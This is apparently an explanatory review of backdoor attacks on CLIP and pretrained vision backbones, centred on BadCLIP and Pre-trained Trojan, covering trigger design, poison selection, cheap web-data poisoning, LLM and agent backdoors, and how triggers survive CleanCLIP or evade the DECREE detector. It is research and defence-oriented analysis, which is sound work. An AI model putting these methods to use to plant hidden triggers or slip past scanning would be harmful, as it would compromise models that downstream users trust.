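# Aishan Liu's backdoor attacks on multimodal and pretrained models, including BadCLIP

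## Backdoors in pretrained models and how they reach users

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in an AI model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Aishan Liu, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, has coauthored a series of papers showing that a backdoor in a published model can keep working after people download and adapt the model. In the two main papers, the trigger is a small image patch. The patch causes a backdoored model that matches pictures with text to label almost any picture as a banana, even after retraining meant to remove backdoors. It also causes object detectors built on a backdoored vision model to report bananas where there are none.

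Liu works on the security and robustness of AI systems. The image-text attack comes from *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. Its first author is Siyuan Liang of the National University of Singapore, and its two corresponding authors are Liu and Ee-Chien Chang. Liu is first author of *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents the attack on detectors and was published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025. The *Aishan Liu* page on dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, also lists backdoor attacks on face-forgery detectors, lane detection, vision-language chat models and robots controlled by language models, and some work on defences.

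### Backdoors, pretraining and fine-tuning

An attacker could plant a backdoor in a supermarket self-checkout that recognises fruit and vegetables by camera. With access to the training data, the attacker adds a few hundred pictures of assorted produce, each showing the same small sticker and labelled "banana". The trained system still recognises produce without the sticker correctly, so the shop's tests don't reveal the backdoor, but a shopper who puts the sticker on a bag of cherries is charged for bananas. The sticker is the trigger, "banana" is the target class (the answer the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present), and the poisoning rate is the share of training pictures that the attacker altered.

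The shop's supplier probably did not train the system from scratch. Liu and colleagues describe the usual process as two steps. A provider first trains a backbone *f* on a very large dataset and publishes the weights as a checkpoint. A developer then adds a task-specific predictor *g* and trains it on a much smaller dataset, a step called fine-tuning. The finished system computes *g*(*f*(*x*)) for an image *x*. The developer may freeze *f* or train it further, but either way starts from what *f* has already learned and usually cannot inspect the data it learned from.

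This helps an attacker because one infected backbone can end up in many products. But the attacker controls only *f*, and doesn't know which predictor someone else will later train, or on what data. The trigger therefore has to change the features that *f* computes strongly enough to change that predictor's output.

### How CLIP works

BadCLIP's victim is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two encoders. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length, so that the two are directly comparable. Training is contrastive: it draws each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, a defence paper, write the loss in full:

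$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

*N* is the number of pairs in the batch, *j* and *k* index the pairs, and *I<sub>j</sub>* and *T<sub>j</sub>* are the embeddings of the *j*-th image and its caption, scaled to length one. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which for these vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ is a positive number adjusted during training, and a smaller τ magnifies differences between scores. The first sum compares each image with all the captions, and the second compares each caption with all the images. Liang and colleagues write out only the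 first sum and call it by its common name, the InfoNCE loss.

Suppose a batch holds two pairs, τ is 0.1, and an image scores 0.8 with its own caption and 0.3 with the other. The fraction inside the logarithm is then about 0.993, so the image adds only 0.007 to the loss before averaging. If the two scores were swapped, it would add 5.0.

The loss formula has no term for whether a caption is true. If an attacker pairs a street scene that carries a patch with the caption "a photo of a banana", the loss falls as the scene's embedding moves towards those of banana captions. Over many such pairs, the patch is the only thing the pictures have in common, so the image encoder learns to associate it with bananas. Bansal and colleagues measured this effect by embedding 500 images with and without a trigger. On a scale from 0 to 4, the two versions of an image were on average 0.4 apart in a clean model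 and 1.62 apart in a poisoned one.

Developers use the trained encoders in two main ways. In zero-shot classification, which needs no further training, the developer writes a caption for every label ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog"), embeds the captions, and gives a new picture the label whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. In a linear probe, the developer uses only the image encoder, keeps it frozen, and trains a simple classifier on the embeddings of labelled pictures. This classifier scores each label by a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. The choice of method matters to an attacker, who can guess where captions about bananas will lie but not where a classifier trained on the developer's own clean pictures will draw its boundaries.

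Researchers measure a backdoor with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model produces the attacker's target. Bansal and colleagues exclude pictures that show the target class from this second measure, since a correct answer would otherwise count as a successful attack. The attacker wants both percentages to be high. Nobody would choose a model with poor clean accuracy, and a sudden drop in it would reveal the tampering.

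### Earlier attacks

Concern about models trained by others predates CLIP. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out that many users outsource training to a cloud provider or fine-tune somebody else's network. They showed that a dishonest supplier could return a network that did very well on the user's own validation samples but misbehaved on inputs the supplier chose.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) extended the attack to CLIP-type models and assumed a weaker attacker, who can only add examples to the training data. With 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million (0.01%), the backdoor succeeded about half the time in zero-shot classification, without significantly reducing clean accuracy. Backdooring ordinary supervised classifiers generally requires a poisoning rate of 1% to 10%, according to *Detecting Backdoor Samples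 in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025).

Contrastive training can reduce the loss on a poisoned pair equally well by moving the image towards the caption or the caption towards the image, but the attacker needs the image to move, because only that plants the backdoor in the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions for the target, reasoning that moving the patched images would be simpler than moving every caption. This worked, and any two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78 in the poisoned model, whereas natural images typically have a similarity of 0.1. They also found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail in a linear probe, which they could not explain.

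In the same year, Jinyuan Jia, Yupei Liu and Neil Gong instead attacked the encoder directly. Their attack, *BadEncoder* (2021), changes a trained image encoder so that classifiers built on it for several tasks all inherit the backdoor. They demonstrated it on an encoder from Google and on CLIP's image encoder.

### What each attacker can see and change

Liu's two main papers draw on both traditions, and each describes more than one attacker.

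| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes | How it reaches the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, main setting | CLIP's structure, weights and pretraining data | The weights, by further training on partly poisoned pairs | The attacker publishes the infected checkpoint and users download it |
| BadCLIP as data poisoning | A CLIP model on which to design the trigger | Image-caption pairs only | Users download the poisoned dataset and train on it |
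| Pre-trained Trojan, main setting | The training data, but not the model | A small share of the training images | An unsuspecting provider trains on the data and publishes the backbone |
| Pre-trained Trojan, re-release | A public model's weights | The weights, by training on a few poisoned images | The attacker offers the altered model on a look-alike page |

In BadCLIP's main setting, which Liang and colleagues model on BadEncoder, the attacker controls training and has full access to the model. Anyone can meet these conditions by downloading OpenAI's public weights and training them a little further. Uploading the result is also easy, but persuading people to use it is hard.

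Liang and colleagues go further and say that their method can "effortlessly manifest as a data poisoning attack", because training follows the standard CLIP recipe. This is true once the patch exists, since the poison then consists of ordinary image-caption pairs that a victim could train on without the attacker's help. But BadCLIP needs a CLIP model to make the patch. It adjusts the patch's pixels against the model's embeddings, and uses the same model to choose which pictures to alter. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in the defence paper *Perturb and Recover*, object that this "requires access to the model to be poisoned", and they class BadCLIP as a grey-box attack, one that needs some access to the model to make its trigger. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) likewise places it among attacks that modify the training process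 rather than those that alter only data.

The strength of this objection depends on how the victim trains the model. If the victim fine-tunes OpenAI's published CLIP on a poisoned dataset, the attacker can get the same weights for free, and the claim holds up reasonably well. If the victim trains a new model from scratch, the attacker has to design the patch on a stand-in and hope it also works on the victim's model. The experiments in the main paper all start from OpenAI's CLIP, so they do not show whether the attack would work in that case.

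Pre-trained Trojan has a stronger claim to needing only data, because Liu and colleagues design its trigger with a separate, publicly known network of a different type from the models they attack. The exception is their re-release route, in which the attacker fine-tunes a public model and so has its weights, despite the paper's general assumption of "no access to the model information". They included this route because poisoning very large models from scratch would cost too much, and they concede that such an attacker would still have trouble reaching users who download from the official site and verify the weights.

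### What it costs to poison web data

Any attack through data also needs a way to get the poison into somebody's training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can do this cheaply by buying expired domains. Large image-text datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the domains have since expired, and whoever buys one can serve any image to everyone who later downloads the dataset. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, the same rate that Carlini and Terzis had used.

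Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, served no poisoned data, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that they could have tampered with. They looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none. Six of the ten datasets in the study now include the integrity checks they recommended, which let a user confirm that an image has not changed since the curator listed it.

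Later work suggests that even 0.01% may be more than an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every size, while 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training text. The backdoors were simple, such as producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, and Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In one set of experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

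Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results on that last point in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to train the models as command-line agents. In the most effective version of the attack, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. The attack still sometimes worked when only 0.0005% of the pretraining text was poisoned.

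Attacks on CLIP also need few poisoned examples, though nobody has shown that a fixed number is enough for image-text models of every size. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which puts the trigger in the text, 50 to 75 poisoned samples in a dataset of 3 million pairs raised the attack's hit rate among the top five and top ten results above 80%.

Both of Liu's attacks seem more likely to reach users through an infected checkpoint that someone uploads and others download than through web poisoning, despite its low price. Buying expired domains gives an attacker control of the images but not the captions. BadCLIP replaces both, so the attacker would have to find domains whose images already have captions about the target class. BadCLIP's main experiments also altered 1,500 of 500,000 pairs, or 0.3%, which is thirty times the rate that $60 would have bought. Pre-trained Trojan mostly poisons ImageNet,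 which has human-checked labels and was not among the ten datasets in the expired-domain study.

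## How BadCLIP ties an image patch to a concept

Someone who downloads a CLIP checkpoint from an unfamiliar source can try to remove a backdoor by retraining the model on clean data, or scan it for signs of one. Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP to survive CleanCLIP, which retrains the whole model, and to evade DECREE, which scans the image encoder.

### CleanCLIP and DECREE

Bansal and colleagues based CleanCLIP on the idea that a backdoor in CLIP is a false link between something in the pictures and something in the captions. They try to break the link by making the model learn about pictures and captions separately. The user fine-tunes the suspect model on clean image-caption pairs with the loss

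$$a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}+b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

Here ℒ<sub>pair</sub> is CLIP's usual contrastive loss. The self-supervised loss ℒ<sub>self</sub> compares pictures only with pictures and captions only with captions. It draws each picture towards a distorted copy of itself and away from copies of the other pictures in the batch. It treats captions the same way, using slightly reworded copies. The positive numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between the two losses. The user doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, because none of the cleaning pictures contains it.

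Fine-tuning needs both losses to weaken the backdoor without losing much clean accuracy. Bansal and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small CLIP model, with a patch of random noise as the trigger. Fine-tuning with ℒ<sub>pair</sub> alone left the attack success rate at 99.8%. Using ℒ<sub>self</sub> alone cut it to 0.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 19% to 13%. Using both cut attack success to 10.5% and left clean accuracy at 18%. On OpenAI's much stronger CLIP, the full method cut the success rate of a similar attack from 94.6% to 17%.

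*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces DECREE, which needs neither labelled data nor knowledge of the attacker's target. It can do without them because backdoors have a side effect it can detect, which is that pictures carrying the trigger bunch together in embedding space. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to random pictures raised their average similarity from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

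DECREE stamps a random pattern on a set of pictures and adjusts it until their embeddings have an average similarity above 0.99, while shrinking the pattern as far as possible. The score is the size of the final pattern divided by the largest size an input could have. Giving unrelated pictures similar embeddings takes a large pattern on a clean encoder but only a small one on a backdoored encoder, which has already been trained to embed triggered pictures close together. Feng and colleagues treat a score below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor.

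On 444 encoders, this rule was right 98% to 99% of the time, depending on the attacker's target. It did worst on one group of CLIP encoders whose backdoors, like BadCLIP's, pointed to captions, missing 3 of 12. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because several captions can describe the same target, so the triggered pictures cluster less tightly.

### The Bayesian argument

Liang and colleagues treat a poisoned model's history as three rounds of learning: pretraining on a dataset 𝒟<sub>0</sub>, poisoning on 𝒟<sub>1</sub>, and cleaning on 𝒟<sub>2</sub>. In each round, Bayes' rule combines what the model has already learned with new data. With Θ for the model's weights, the cleaning round is

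$$P(\Theta\mid\mathcal{D}_2,\mathcal{D}_1)\propto P(\mathcal{D}_2\mid\Theta)\,P(\Theta\mid\mathcal{D}_1)$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor measures how plausible a set of weights is after poisoning, and *P*(𝒟<sub>2</sub> | Θ) measures how well those weights fit the clean data. For CLIP, the fit is the product of the fractions inside the logarithms of the contrastive loss, so lowering the loss is the same as improving the fit.

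Liang and colleagues conclude that poisoning should change the weights as little as possible, because a defender may scan the model for signs of change. They also conclude that the poisoned examples should resemble the clean data a defender will use, because cleaning corrects the model only where the two datasets conflict. If a patched street scene already has nearly the same embedding as a real banana, further training on real bananas should change the patched scene's embedding very little.

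This argument motivates the design but doesn't prove that it will work. It assumes that cleaning returns the model to its original state, but fine-tuning can also lead to different weights that make the patch ineffective. The experiments show that cleaning doesn't restore the original model. When Liang and colleagues applied CleanCLIP to a model with no backdoor, its accuracy fell from 59.69% to 55.44%.

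The supplementary material to *BadCLIP* goes further and presents a theorem that cleaning cannot effectively remove such a backdoor. Let *M* be the poisoned banana pairs, and let cleaning take one small training step of size ε. To a first approximation, the loss on *M* changes by

$$-\varepsilon\,\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}(M),\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_2)\rangle$$

Each gradient ∇ℒ is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest. If the two gradients don't point in opposing directions, their inner product is zero or positive, and a step that improves the model on clean data cannot make it worse on the poisoned pairs. The algebra is correct, but the theorem assumes this condition. The supplement infers it from the assumption that poisoned pairs and real banana pairs have similar distributions, which is what the attacker has to achieve. The approximation also covers only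 a single small step, whereas cleaning takes thousands of steps.

### Designing the patch

The attacker first designs the patch by adjusting its pixels on a clean CLIP model with frozen weights. The text term, ℒ<sub>t</sub>, moves patched pictures towards captions about the target.

Suppose a zero-shot classifier has only two labels, "apple" and "banana", and a temperature of 0.01. A photo of an apple scores 0.28 for "apple" and 0.22 for "banana". Dividing the gap of 0.06 by the temperature gives 6, so the odds are *e*<sup>6</sup>, or about 400 to 1, in favour of "apple", and the probability of "banana" is about 0.2%. If a patch then raises the "banana" score to 0.31 without changing the "apple" score, "banana" leads by 0.03. The odds are now *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 20 to 1, in favour of "banana", and its probability is about 95%. The patch therefore only has to move the image a short way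 in embedding space to change the answer.

The design follows from the advice to change the weights little. A clean model does not associate an arbitrary patch, such as random noise, with "banana", so poisoning has to create the whole association. If the patch already pushes pictures towards "banana", poisoning can change the weights less.

Designing the patch this way also makes the results harder to interpret, because the patch might sometimes fool a clean model. The main comparison in Liang and colleagues' paper doesn't show how often the patch works before any poisoning, because they leave the clean model's attack success rate blank.

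The image term moves patched pictures towards real photographs of the target. It has two parts: ℒ<sup>p</sup> is the distance from the patched pictures to photographs of bananas, and ℒ<sup>n</sup> is minus the distance from the patched pictures to their own unpatched originals, which show other things. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_t+\lambda_1\max\left(0,\ \mathcal{L}^p+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}^n+\eta\right)$$

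where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are weights and η is a margin. Take λ<sub>2</sub> as 1 and the margin as 0.2. A patched picture at a distance of 0.9 from a banana photo and 0.4 from its original gives 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the attacker keeps adjusting the patch. At distances of 0.3 and 0.8 the sum is negative, the maximum is zero, and the image term has no further effect.

CLIP's training only requires a picture to score higher with its own caption than with others, so captions and photographs of the same thing can have different locations in the embedding space. A patch designed using only captions could therefore make CLIP label a picture "banana" in zero-shot classification, yet leave the picture's embedding some way from those of real banana photographs, the kind of image in a defender's clean dataset.

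### Choosing the pictures to poison

Once the patch is ready, the attacker adds it to some training pictures and replaces their captions with real captions about bananas, such as "cheerful baby is eating a banana", an example from the supplement. Earlier attacks mostly used stock phrases such as "a photo of a large banana", which look less like the captions in ordinary web data.

Liang and colleagues also choose which pictures to alter. A third are boundary cases, pictures without bananas that the clean model comes close to labelling as bananas. Another third are the pictures that the model rates least like bananas, and the rest are random. This variety is meant to teach the model to respond to the patch whatever else is in the picture.

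### How well the backdoor survives

Liang and colleagues started from OpenAI's CLIP and trained it further on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which they had poisoned. The target was always "banana". The patch covered about 0.5% of each picture, and larger patches improved the attack only slightly. They tested the poisoned model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared BadCLIP with earlier attacks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Plain fine-tuning" means cleaning the model with the contrastive loss alone.

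| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | Linear probe, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (patch of random noise) | 96.34 | 64.52 | 17.13 | 0.18 |
| Blended (faint noise over the whole picture) | 97.69 | 57.85 | 18.43 | 0.05 |
| TrojVQA (optimised patch and a trigger word) | 98.21 | 84.50 | 44.30 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 92.50 | 89.60 | 99.14 |

Without a defence, BadCLIP is barely better than the older attacks, but it is much better after the model is cleaned. Against CleanCLIP, BadCLIP's success rate was 89.60%, compared with 44.30% for TrojVQA, the best of the earlier attacks, which other researchers first designed for models that answer questions about pictures. This difference is the "+45.3%" in the abstract of the BadCLIP paper. The backdoor lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 59.69% for the original model to 58.60%.

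A defender may not have clean data from the same source as the attacker's. When Liang and colleagues cleaned the model with captioned photographs from other collections, attack success was 87.21% with SBU Captions and 79.96% with COCO. The trigger also still worked after CleanCLIP on more than 90% of unusual test pictures, including sketches and artworks.

In a test that was harder for the attack, the defender had the poisoned dataset and used a method called ABL to find suspicious pairs. After the defender removed the 2,000 most suspicious pairs and trained on the rest, BadCLIP's attack success rate was 89.03%, compared with 70.01% for the noise patch.

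The gap between BadCLIP and earlier attacks is largest with a linear probe. None of the earlier attacks in the comparison reached 0.2%, which fits the linear-probe failures that Carlini and Terzis could not explain. BadCLIP reached 99.14%, and 66.40% after CleanCLIP. The image term is a likely reason, because it places patched pictures near pictures of bananas, and a linear probe learns from real photographs. The published ablation doesn't test this explanation because it covers only zero-shot classification.

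DECREE scored BadCLIP at 0.136, above the 0.1 threshold below which it flags a model as backdoored. The clean model scored 0.167, and the other attacks that Liang and colleagues scanned scored between 0.017 and 0.054. DECREE therefore missed the real trigger, which is far smaller than the pattern it found. One plausible reason is that DECREE searches for a pattern that makes embeddings almost identical, whereas a backdoor only has to bring each picture closer to "banana" than to any other label.

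Feng and colleagues had tried to evade their own detector by training an encoder to keep triggered pictures apart. This achieved a score of 0.14 but cut attack success from 99.9% to 69.9%, and they concluded that an attacker would struggle to combine evasion with a high success rate. BadCLIP achieved nearly the same score and kept its success rate, although on a different model and task.

Still, 0.136 is below the clean model's score, and a threshold of 0.15 would have caught the backdoor. Feng and colleagues note that a slightly higher threshold would also catch the caption-based backdoors they had missed. The BadCLIP results include only one clean model for comparison, so they don't show how many false alarms a higher threshold would cause. A DECREE score also doesn't measure how far the weights have moved, so it only indirectly supports the claim that BadCLIP changes them little.

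### What each part adds

Liang and colleagues tested versions of the attack with parts removed. Before cleaning, every version succeeded on more than 97% of pictures. After CleanCLIP, the success rate was 74.47% with the text term alone, 65.24% with the image term alone, and 87.56% with both, so each term contributes something the other doesn't. Choosing the pictures as well raised the rate to 89.60%, but that gain is only two points, and the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs.

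In the supplement's tests with the text term alone, a patch designed on stock phrases had a 60.96% attack success rate after CleanCLIP. Using real captions raised the rate to 72.53%, and randomly distorting the pictures and rewording the captions during the design raised it to 74.47%. These choices affected detection more. The raw sizes the supplement gives for DECREE's patterns correspond to scores of about 0.05 with stock phrases, just under 0.1 with real captions, and 0.19 with distortion and rewording as well, which is higher than the clean model's score.

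Both parts of the image term also contribute to the attack. Moving patched pictures only towards bananas gave an attack success rate of 58.18% after cleaning, and also moving them away from their originals raised it to 65.24%.

The results on picture choice are stranger. In tests with a text-only patch, random pictures gave 72.53% after CleanCLIP, the least banana-like pictures 59.58%, and the boundary pictures 24.54%. A mixture of all three did best, at 78.44%. The supplement reports that boundary pictures are more sensitive to cleaning but doesn't explain why. Perhaps they are already so close to "banana" that the model can fit their new captions without learning much about the patch.

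### Limits of the evidence

All the original BadCLIP experiments use "banana" as the target and one version of CLIP, with a ResNet-50 network as its image encoder. The supplement adds test sets and cleaning data but no other target class or architecture. Bananas are easy to recognise and common in web photographs. An attacker would have fewer real pictures and captions to imitate if the target were rare or abstract.

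The main result also depends on how thoroughly the defender cleans the model. CleanCLIP used 100,000 clean pairs according to the main paper, but 10,000 according to the supplement. The difference could be important. In Bansal and colleagues' tests on a small model, a noise patch still succeeded 53% of the time after cleaning with 10,000 pairs, but only 10.5% of the time with 100,000. When Singh and colleagues ran CleanCLIP with 250,000 pairs on the BadCLIP team's poisoned model, attack success fell to 40.1%, less than half the published figure. On a CLIP model with a different image encoder, ViT-B/32, it fell from 95.0% to 19.6%.

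BadCLIP's patch still did better in those tests than random noise, which fell to 14.5% on the ResNet-50 model. But Singh and colleagues also made a patch of coloured stripes without access to the model, and it kept 62.3%, though with a slightly higher poisoning rate. A patch can therefore get past CleanCLIP without careful optimisation.

Later tests by some of the original team also gave lower figures. *BadCLIP++*, a 2026 follow-up by Liang and colleagues without Aishan Liu, reports a 76.00% success rate for the original attack on an ImageNet linear probe, rather than 99.14%, and a DECREE detection rate of 30%. However, it also found that poisoned data designed on ResNet-50 could carry over to other architectures, with 89.26% success on ViT-B/32.

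Linear probes favour an attacker because the developer never changes the encoder. Bansal and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole image encoder on 50,000 labelled pictures, and the success rates of all four attacks they tested dropped to almost zero. Liang and colleagues did not run this test in their BadCLIP experiments, although many developers adapt models this way.

### The other BadCLIP

A different attack with the same name appeared at the same conference, CVPR 2024, in *BadCLIP: Trigger-Aware Prompt Learning for Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023). It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and targets prompt learning, a way to adapt CLIP that takes little compute. In prompt learning, the developer replaces the words around a label ("a photo of a ...") with trainable numbers.

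In their version, a small added network produces those numbers from the picture. The attacker trains this network together with a trigger, faint noise spread over the whole picture, so that the trigger changes both the picture's embedding and the labels' embeddings. The attacker needs only 16 pictures per class, and attack success exceeded 99% on most of the 11 datasets. The victim is a customer who buys prompt learning from a dishonest supplier. Scanning or replacing the CLIP checkpoint would not help, because the backdoor is in the added network.

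Bai and colleagues mention the paper by Liang and colleagues as parallel work with the same method name, but later papers don't always make clear which BadCLIP they mean. In *SABRE-FL* (2025), for example, a defence for prompt learning across many users' devices, "BadCLIP" refers to the attack by Bai and colleagues. A success rate or defence reported for "BadCLIP" may therefore not apply to the image patch that Liang and colleagues designed.

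## Backdoors that carry over to other vision tasks and to chat models

BadCLIP's backdoor survived in a linear probe, which gives one label to a whole picture. Many developers need more from a pretrained backbone. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it, and instance segmentation also marks which pixels belong to each object. In the Pre-trained Trojan paper, Liu and colleagues try to give an image classifier a backdoor that still works after a developer builds a detector on the classifier. The attacker wants the detector to draw a box around the trigger wherever it appears and label it a banana.

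### Why the backdoor usually vanishes

Liu and colleagues first tried seven older attacks. They poisoned ImageNet, trained a ResNet-50 classifier on it, froze the network and trained a detector on top. With 10% of the training pictures poisoned, the BadNets patch worked on 99.99% of pictures in classification and 0.03% in detection. Blended, the best of the older attacks in detection, fell from 99.99% to 9.37%, and none of the others reached 2%.

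Part of the explanation is that an ordinary attack teaches the model only a weak link between the patch alone and the attacker's label. A poisoned example is a street scene with a patch on it, labelled "banana". The model can fit that label by linking "banana" to the patch together with its surroundings. This is enough for a classifier, which always receives the whole picture, but a detector labels one region at a time, and a tight box around the patch contains little else.

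Changing the task can also weaken the backdoor. Liu and colleagues argue that predictors for different tasks rely on different high-level features, so a new predictor can ignore a pattern that only the old classifier used. The developer's own training pictures don't contain the patch, so the new predictor doesn't learn from them to treat it as a banana.

### Giving the trigger a banana's texture

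Image networks rely heavily on texture, and a backbone's simple features are useful for many tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore give the trigger the texture of the target. If the target is a banana, a detector that has to learn what bananas look like from real photographs may also respond to the trigger's banana-like texture, even though the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

They make the trigger by style transfer, a technique best known for redrawing photographs in the manner of a painting. A cartoon supplies the shapes, and 40 photographs of bananas supply the colours and texture. A separate network measures both. Let *F<sup>h,w,c</sup>*(*x*) be the strength with which feature *c* responds at row *h* and column *w* of image *x*. The texture of the image is then its Gram matrix:

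$$G_{c,c'}(x)=\frac{1}{CHW}\sum_{h,w}F^{h,w,c}(x)\,F^{h,w,c'}(x)$$

*C*, *H* and *W* are the numbers of features, rows and columns. An entry is large if its two features respond strongly in the same places. Suppose one feature responds to yellow and another to brown speckles. If both respond with strength 1 at the same two positions and nowhere else, the sum is 2, wherever those positions are. If they respond at different positions, the sum is 0. The matrix therefore records that yellow and brown speckles occur together, but not where they occur.

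The style loss is the squared difference between the trigger's Gram matrix and those of the banana photographs, averaged over the photographs. The content loss compares the trigger with the cartoon position by position, which preserves the cartoon's shapes. The trigger generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$$

where α sets the balance. The balance matters a great deal. Attack success in detection was 88.42% at the best setting tested, 34.62% with a tenth of that weight on style, and 23.91% with ten times as much. Liu and colleagues suspect that too much style makes the trigger so similar to the target that a backdoor is hard to embed. This is plausible, since a classifier that already labels the trigger "banana" has little left to learn from it. BadCLIP's designers wanted nearly the opposite, a patch that pushes pictures towards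 the target before any poisoning.

The attack's success also depended on the number of reference photographs. With "zebra" as the target, the success rate rose from 14.80% with five photographs to 91.40% with 40, and adding more brought no further gain. The cartoon used as the content image mattered much less. Four different content images all gave success rates above 79%.

### Training on the trigger alone

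Liu and colleagues also change the poisoned examples. They place the trigger on a blank white image instead of a photograph, at a random size and position, and label the result "banana". Because the image contains nothing else, the model has to link the label to the trigger itself.

They tested this by pasting the same textured trigger on ordinary photographs, which cut attack success in detection from 88.20% to 20.35%. This was still more than twice the best result for an older attack, with a hundredth as much poisoned data, so the texture helps too. But the explanation doesn't entirely fit the results for grey and black backgrounds, which gave 66.21% and 70.21% although both are as empty as the white one. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

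The blank images are also easy to spot. The attack uses 1,300 of them, or 0.1% of ImageNet, which is about as many images as an average one of its 1,000 classes contains. Adding them would roughly double the number of images labeled "banana", and about half of that class would then be cartoons on a white background. Liu and colleagues argue that filtering a very large dataset takes too long, but the provider would only need to open one folder to see these images.

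### How well it works

The table gives attack success rates in per cent from the 2023 preprint. COCO is a standard set of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and KITTI is a set of driving scenes.

| Backbone and task | Target class | Pre-trained Trojan | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet detection | Banana | 88.20 | 9.37 (Blended, with 100 times the poison) |
| ResNet-50, COCO detection | Banana, umbrella, orange, zebra | 86.64 to 99.00 | 6.90 (best older attack, banana) |
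| ResNet-50, COCO segmentation | The same four | 88.90 to 99.60 | 3.35 (best older attack, banana) |
| Self-supervised ResNet-50, COCO detection | Banana | 37.60 | 0.40 (BadEncoder) |
| ViTAEv2-B, COCO detection | Banana | 52.90 | 0.70 (clean model) |
| ViTAEv2-H, COCO detection | Banana | 55.60 | Not reported |
| DLA34, KITTI 3D detection | Car | 11.86 | 0.00 (clean model) |
| ResNet-50, KITTI 3D detection | Car | 10.40 | 0.00 (clean model) |

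The backdoor worked well on ordinary ResNet-50 backbones. It succeeded with four target classes and carried over from ImageNet to a different set of photographs. It also reduced the detector's performance only slightly. On ImageNet, mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects, fell from 54.76 to 53.72. The trigger is fairly large, covering about 3.5% of a test picture, seven times the share that BadCLIP's patch covers. Halving the trigger's width and height cut the success rate to 42.10%.

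A self-supervised backbone is harder to attack because its training uses no labels, so the attacker can't label images containing the trigger as bananas. Liu and colleagues instead trained a clean encoder further, moving the trigger's embedding towards those of banana photographs and keeping other embeddings near their original values. BadEncoder, which attacks encoders in a similar way, succeeded on 73.71% of pictures in classification but almost never in detection. Liu and colleagues' attack had a 37.60% success rate in detection, which is a clear improvement but well below the supervised results.

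ViTAEv2-B and ViTAEv2-H are vision transformers with 0.1 and 0.6 billion parameters. Here Liu and colleagues used their re-release route, adding the backdoor to a trained public model. The smaller model's clean accuracy fell from 84.71% to 80.76%, and its detection score fell from 54.60 to 50.10. A developer could notice these drops by comparing the downloaded model's scores with the published ones. The results also list a 100% attack success rate in classification for the clean ViTAEv2-B. Either this is an error, or the textured trigger fools that classifier without a backdoor. In detection, the clean model falsely detected a banana only 0.70% of the time, so the backdoor clearly causes the false detections there.

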